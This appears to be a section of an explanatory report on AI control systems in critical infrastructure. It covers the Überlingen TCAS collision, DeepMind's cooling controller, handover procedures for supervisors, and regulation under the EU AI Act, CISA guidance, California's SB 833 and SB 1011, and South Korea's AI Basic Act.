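An automatic system can also conflict with a person. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

An air traffic controller in Zurich, handling two workstations alone, noticed the danger late. He told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS signalled the same crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

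TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so the controller did not know which ones the crews had received. Maintenance work had also disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. The crews could have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller.

German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The airline crew's manual described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, while other guidance told pilots to follow it. Seventeen months earlier, a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide. The international rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft.

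It makes sense to give the machine priority here because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and the crews have only seconds to respond. This does not mean that an AI should overrule a supervisor in a control room. For the invented utility, a reasonable order of priority would be the interlocks first, the supervisor's stop command second and the assistant last. A supervisor in a hurry then could not override an interlock that protects a repair crew, and the assistant could not continue after the supervisor stopped it.

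The utility has to settle this order before an emergency and practise it with everyone who may give instructions, including neighbouring utilities. It should also immediately show each automatic action to anyone who might otherwise call for the opposite. In Zurich, the controller repeated his instruction to descend after TCAS had told the crew to climb.

### DeepMind's cooling controller

The AI used to cool Google's data centres is an early example of one that acts within operating limits and has a fallback. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018 the companies announced a version that controlled the equipment directly.

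Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chooses the combination that should use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. It discards actions in which it has too little confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against limits that staff have set. Staff can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time, and the switch happens automatically if something goes wrong.

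Five minutes is longer than the invented supervisor's 220 seconds, so a person could in principle have approved each change. But reviewing all 288 changes a day at 90 seconds each would take more than seven hours. Workload can therefore be a reason to replace approval with operating limits even when there is enough time for each decision.

DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30% after the controller had run for some months, up from 12% at the start. It also acknowledged that narrow limits ruled out some settings that would have saved more. These are the companies' own figures. Mistakes in cooling computers are also fairly easy to correct in time, since temperatures change slowly and conventional cooling can take over at any point.

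DeepMind later tried a similar approach outside Google, with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported that a reinforcement-learning system controlling the cooling of two commercial sites used about 9% less energy at one and 13% less at the other than the existing controls. The savings were smaller than in Google's data centres, but the sites and the methods of comparison differed. The controller at Yokkaichi follows much the same safety principles.

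### Handing control back to people

A fallback is easier to provide for a cooling system, where conventional rules can take over completely, than for a control room where staff have to do the AI's work themselves. Those staff need enough warning, a clear picture of the system's current state and recent practice in manual operation.

The warning has to come early enough for a slow supervisor to take over. If the invented assistant detects that its data are failing, it should hand over at once instead of continuing until it reaches its limits. If it stops without warning, conventional automation has to keep the grid steady until a person is ready. In the invented control room, this would mean at least 430 seconds, because 220 is only the average. If conventional automation can't hold the grid for that long, the utility should not let the assistant do the task.

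The supervisor also has to be able to see quickly what they are taking over. The handover screen might show:

- which breakers the assistant has moved in the last hour, and why
- any command that is still waiting or only partly complete
- which lines or voltages are closest to their limits, and how long each can remain there
- which data may be wrong, and which automatic systems are still running

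Handover should cancel the assistant's waiting commands by default, so that none takes effect after the supervisor has started to do something else. The supervisor should get information directly from the equipment where possible, not from the assistant. The assistant should get control back only when the supervisor decides to return it, because otherwise the two might keep passing control back and forth.

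Staff also need to practise the whole handover, including the part after they take control. The Iberian blackout shows how much can go wrong with rarely used procedures. Power Magazine reports that several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid failed, some power stations intended for restarting it were difficult to start, and some companies' voice communications broke down. The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, and at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks.

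Three years between exercises may be reasonable at a national level, but it is far too long for a supervisor who may have to take over from an AI within minutes. The utility could switch the assistant off for part of a quiet shift every month and practise handling sudden failures in the simulator. It should also try a full day without the assistant, because repairs may take longer than a drill. If staff fall behind after a few hours, the utility needs to have more people on call or give the assistant less work before it can rely on manual operation as a fallback.

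## What laws and regulators require

Location mainly determines whether the law requires infrastructure operators to test AI systems in stages, monitor them for drift and practise taking over from them. The European Union has adopted detailed rules, but those for infrastructure take effect only in December 2027. The United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance, and California's legislature considered two bills on human approval of AI actions but passed neither. South Korea's law is already in force but is less specific than the EU's rules.

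| Rule | Who is covered | What must be tested | What must be monitored | Who must be able to intervene | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vendors and users of AI safety components in power, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure | The product, by its vendor, before sale | Performance in use, by vendor and user | Trained staff who can override or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 |
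| Guidance from CISA and eight partners | Infrastructure operators that use AI in OT | The system, first on test equipment | Inputs, outputs and limits for safe behaviour | Staff, who can also return to non-AI systems | No |
| California's SB 833 | State agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure | Performance and safety, once a year | All operations, in real time | A person who approves each action, with an exception | Did not pass |
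| California's SB 1011, as amended | Gas and electric utilities | Left to the state regulator | Left to the state regulator | A person who approves high-risk uses | Did not pass |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop "high-impact" AI or offer services with it | Left to the business's risk management plan | Left to the same plan | People who supervise the system | Since 22 January 2026 |

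### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties, short of bans, on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals mostly come under separate rules for medical devices. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. These are usually the product vendor and the infrastructure operator, but a utility that builds its own system is both.

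Under the EU AI Act, the vendor must test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act does not require anyone to approve each action. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

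The infrastructure operator must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The operator must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may be dangerous. The vendor must collect data on how its product performs throughout its life.

These duties match much of what a careful utility would do anyway, but they leave gaps. Because the duty to test falls on the vendor, a utility could comply without testing the installed system with its own screens and staff, unless the vendor's instructions call for it. The utility must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but six months of logs is not enough to compare one January with the last and tell drift from seasonal change.

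A vendor normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if there is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" may exclude many disruptions, since utilities repair most power cuts within a day. Near misses do not count either, although they are the main source of evidence about a system that rarely fails.

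In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Under one change, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model or tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use this agreement to obtain notice of model updates. Another change weakens a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. A separate, stricter training duty covers those who oversee high-risk systems.

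The amendment also postponed the rules for this category, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, missing technical standards were one reason. Vendors that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

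Some systems will be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies a grace period for existing systems. Under the original Act, a system already on the market when the rules take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A utility that installs an assistant in November 2027 might therefore avoid the rules for years, though replacing the underlying language model would probably end the exemption.

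### What counts as a safety component

All these duties depend on whether an AI system is a "safety component". Under the amended Act, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

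In May 2026, two months before the amendment, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the result for infrastructure as "a narrow gateway". The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals |
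| Acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
| Detects heavy objects on a weak bridge | Patrols a heating plant as a robot that can only detect problems |
| Controls the fire alarms in a data centre | Forecasts electricity demand |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Warns a grid control centre that a power cut is coming |

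The systems in the right-hand column mostly inform people or help them plan, while other safeguards remain in place. This is a reasonable way to spare low-risk tools from paperwork, but the last example is questionable. The Commission argues that the warning system only adds to the control centre's options, and that a false warning would not itself cause a power cut. This argument doesn't address missed warnings, and FirstEnergy's alarm software did its damage in 2003 by failing to raise alarms.

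The example of a system that forecasts grid imbalances is harder still to reconcile with the law. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and so disrupt supply, but it considers the link to harm too indirect. Under the amended Act, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies even if its purpose is efficiency. The Commission may therefore have to change which systems it excludes. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026, after an extension, and that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

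The assistant in the invented control room seems to belong in the category. One of its recommendations might restore power to a line while people are working on it, so its failure would endanger them. Its vendor could instead describe it as a planning tool that gives a supervisor more options, much like the outage warning, and has an interest in doing so. If that description prevailed, the assistant would fall outside the category and none of the high-risk duties would apply to it.

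### Guidance in the United States

CISA's guidance of December 2025 covers every use of AI in operational technology (OT), whether or not the AI legally counts as a safety component. The guidance carries the names of nine agencies from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, but it creates no legal duties.

CISA advises infrastructure operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they still want AI, they should test it on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems, and only then in production. They should record what safe behaviour looks like, so that they know when to intervene, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. They should also log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of the staff.

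The guidance on contracts is that buyers should ask vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and should keep the power to switch AI features off. They should also find out whether the product can run on their own premises without a constant internet connection. Where possible, data should flow only out of the OT network, so that the AI does not give attackers a permanent way in.

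The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Taken literally, this permits the invented assistant, because the supervisor makes the decision. But if the supervisor approves recommendations without reading them, the language model is in effect making the safety decisions, and the approval records would not show this.

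The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. NIST's planned profile is meant to help. In their concept note of April 2026, Sheh and Stanley list needs that the profile will address, including rigorous testing, systems that fail safely, and "deterministic behavior", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Most language models do not behave this way by default. Sheh and Stanley invite infrastructure operators and others to contribute, but give no date for a draft.

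The profile is also meant to give infrastructure operators more confidence to deploy AI agents. That need not conflict with safety, but the profile will help only if its tests can also lead an operator to decide against deploying one.

### Two California bills and New York's order

California came closest to requiring human approval by law. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. The bill covered state agencies that operate, manage or oversee critical infrastructure, but not private utilities. It would have required a person to monitor each AI system in real time and approve any plan or action before it took effect.

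CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required AI accidents to be reported within four hours if there was an urgent threat to the public. Accidents included significant disruptions of more than an hour and any failure in which staff had to step in to prevent harm, so the requirement would have covered near misses that the EU's definition leaves out. Technology companies objected that the reports would contain confidential data and attract hackers, and McNerney removed the requirement.

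The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, and an Assembly committee supported it by 15 to 0. It then stalled in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which examines costs and held the bill on 13 August 2026. The committee's staff had estimated that the state's agencies together might have to spend tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year, partly on six new posts.

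By then McNerney had tried again with SB 1011, a bill covering gas and electric utilities (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). Its first version was much stricter than SB 833. It would have barred utilities from using high-risk automated systems that acted by themselves, and required a licensed engineer to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision.

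Each system would also have had to spend 18 months in a "staging mode", with a person approving every change, unless the regulators chose a different period. Eighteen months is long enough to cover every season. At 50 recommendations a day, the invented assistant would make about 27,000 in that time. If none of them failed, that would be almost enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.01%. But a hosted language model might not stay the same for that long. At the rate of 0.9 changes a year that Chauvin and colleagues measured, it would change once or twice during the test, and each new version ought to restart the 18 months.

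After objections from utilities and committee staff, McNerney replaced most of the bill. The version described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) would have required the California Public Utilities Commission to write standards by 1 January 2028, including human approval of AI that is high-risk, safety-sensitive or has a material effect on operations. It would also have let the commission ban a model that would harm the service. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill went to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request. Both bills lapsed when the two-year legislative session ended in November.

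New York's regulators have started with a simpler requirement, ordering utilities in September 2026 to report their use of AI twice a year. Reporting will not stop an unsafe action, but regulators would struggle to write sensible standards without knowing what AI utilities use. The California Senate's analysts say it is not clear that the state's regulator has this information from every utility.

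The value of such reports depends on how they define the systems to be reported. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) mentions a state survey in which all 198 agencies that replied said they had no high-risk automated systems. The committee found this hard to reconcile with agencies' many uses of AI. The survey defined "high-risk" by the effect on people's legal rights or their access to services such as housing and credit, so an agency could honestly leave out a system that manages traffic. New York's utilities could likewise omit a forecasting tool or an AI feature in a purchased device if the order does not clearly cover it.

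### South Korea and aviation

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's rules for infrastructure will take effect almost two years later. The Korean act defines "high-impact" AI by sector and by its possible effect on life, safety or basic rights. The sectors include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power and transport. Businesses must have a risk management plan, explain the AI's results as far as is technically feasible, keep records and ensure human supervision.

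South Korea's Act leaves much of the detail to decrees and guidelines, and its maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's Act, breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost a company €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. South Korea will produce evidence sooner about whether broad duties change what companies do, but its low fines may make that evidence hard to apply elsewhere.

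A regulator that covers only one sector can write more precise rules. The EU leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft and air traffic control to aviation law, which will eventually have to include equivalents of the AI Act's main technical duties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. AI assists a person at level 1, works with a person as a team at level 2, and acts much more independently at level 3. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels. The agency proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

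EASA also expects developers to define the conditions in which a system is designed to work and to gather evidence that it performs well there, much like the operating limits a utility might set. For questions of human control, classifying systems by how they share work with people is more useful than asking whether something is a safety component, because it focuses on what the person still has to do. But EASA can build on long experience of certifying aircraft before they fly. No comparable authority certifies the software in every control room or water works, and a small water company could not afford an aviation-style approval for each tool.

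### Whether a person should approve every action

Supporters of the California bills emphasize how severe the harm could be. McNerney argued that AI makes things up, and that without oversight its mistakes could wreck equipment, cut off thousands of homes or endanger lives. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wrote that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure" and that one serious accident would cost far more than the bill. CISA gives a reason unrelated to catching errors, which is that involving people in decisions keeps them trained for an emergency.

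Supporters also pointed out that legal frameworks elsewhere, including the EU's, call for human oversight. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each action.

The main objection is that many protective devices have to act before anyone can approve the action. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), the first version of that bill would have covered SCADA systems, valves that shut off gas in an earthquake, and automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault was temporary. Utilities have relied on such equipment for years. The bill did not exempt systems already in use, so this equipment might have had to spend 18 months in staging. The California Municipal Utilities Association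 called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities.

The utilities had an interest in avoiding regulation, but the committee's staff reached much the same conclusion about reclosers and gas valves, and the timings support it. The supervisor in the invented control room needs 220 seconds to deal with a new problem. If an earthquake broke a gas pipe, gas would escape throughout that time. In a storm that triggered 100 reclosers in an hour, even routine reviews of 90 seconds each would take two and a half hours. For devices like these, compulsory approval would make the service more dangerous.

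A recloser follows a simple rule that engineers can test exhaustively, but a language model that recommends switching follows no such rule. The amended SB 1011 accordingly dropped the broad term "automated decision system" and covered only AI models. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the new definition was still wide enough to include outage management systems and power plant controls. The definition covers any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, and lawyers could disagree about which older software that includes.

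A better dividing line would be how much time there is to act and how bad a mistake would be, whatever the technology. Restoring power to a line after repairs can usually wait a few minutes, and a mistake can kill someone, so a law could reasonably require human approval. Reviewing all 50 of the hypothetical assistant's daily recommendations takes 75 minutes, so requiring approval would not amount to a ban. Stopping a voltage collapse cannot wait, so the law should require people to approve the operating limits in advance and an independent device to enforce them.

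Under SB 833, if an agency's oversight staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. The Assembly committee's analysts welcomed this flexibility. But that phrase could cover approval that is merely inconvenient as well as approval that is physically too slow, and the agency's own staff would have decided which it was. A periodic review also comes after any harm has been done, and the bill did not require an agency that gave up prior approval to limit what the AI could do.

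Even where approval is practical, a law can require it but cannot guarantee that anyone is paying attention. In the invented control room, a supervisor who caught 9% of the unsafe recommendations would comply with an approval rule just as well as one who caught 90%. The EU's requirement that people remain aware of automation bias has a similar weakness, because learning about the bias did not help Skitka's students notice what the aid had missed. A regulator would learn more by asking for the results of tests with planted errors, such as how many the supervisors caught in the past six months.

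The dispute was also about jobs. Labour unions sponsored SB 1011, and its first version required 180 days' notice before a utility introduced an automated system that would materially affect workers' duties, staffing or training. Protecting jobs is a different aim from protecting the public, but the two can coincide. For example, a utility that dismisses the people who know how to switch by hand also loses its fallback for when the automated system fails.

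### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

In December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a warning by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky that adoption is moving faster than safeguards. The dates give this some support. ENEOS Materials has let an AI run two valves since 2022, and California ISO began its pilot in 2025, but the EU's rules for infrastructure will not apply until the end of 2027, and NIST's profile is still a plan.

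One argument for advice over law is that it can keep pace with the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the rules for infrastructure will have taken more than six years to come into effect. CISA and its partners could publish advice on language models and AI agents without waiting for a legislature, and they can revise it when the technology changes. Advice can also be more ambitious than law, because staff at a water works can ignore it if it is wrong for their plant, whereas a mistaken law might have disabled every recloser in California.

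Existing safety law still applies when a utility installs AI. California already gives utilities two hours during working hours, and four hours at other times, to report an accident that kills someone or puts them in hospital. SB 1011's first version would have given them 24 hours to report accidents caused by automated systems, so the committee's staff thought the new rule might be laxer than the existing one. But general safety rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and the Senate's analysts were unsure whether the regulator had reviewed them with AI in mind.

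The infrastructure operators most likely to follow voluntary guidance are those that need it least. A large utility has engineers who can read 25 pages of CISA guidance and lawyers who can negotiate with a vendor. A small utility may have neither, and its vendor can decline to say when it changes a model. A legal duty would help the small utility because the vendor would owe every customer the same information.

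Binding rules are best suited to duties that cost little and do not depend on local conditions. Such rules could require vendors to announce model changes in advance, and require utilities to register any AI that can affect equipment, report near misses, and show each year that their stop command and fallback work. Alert thresholds, review times and the length of each test stage vary too much between services to fix by statute, so regulators could leave them to guidance and ask each infrastructure operator to justify its choices.
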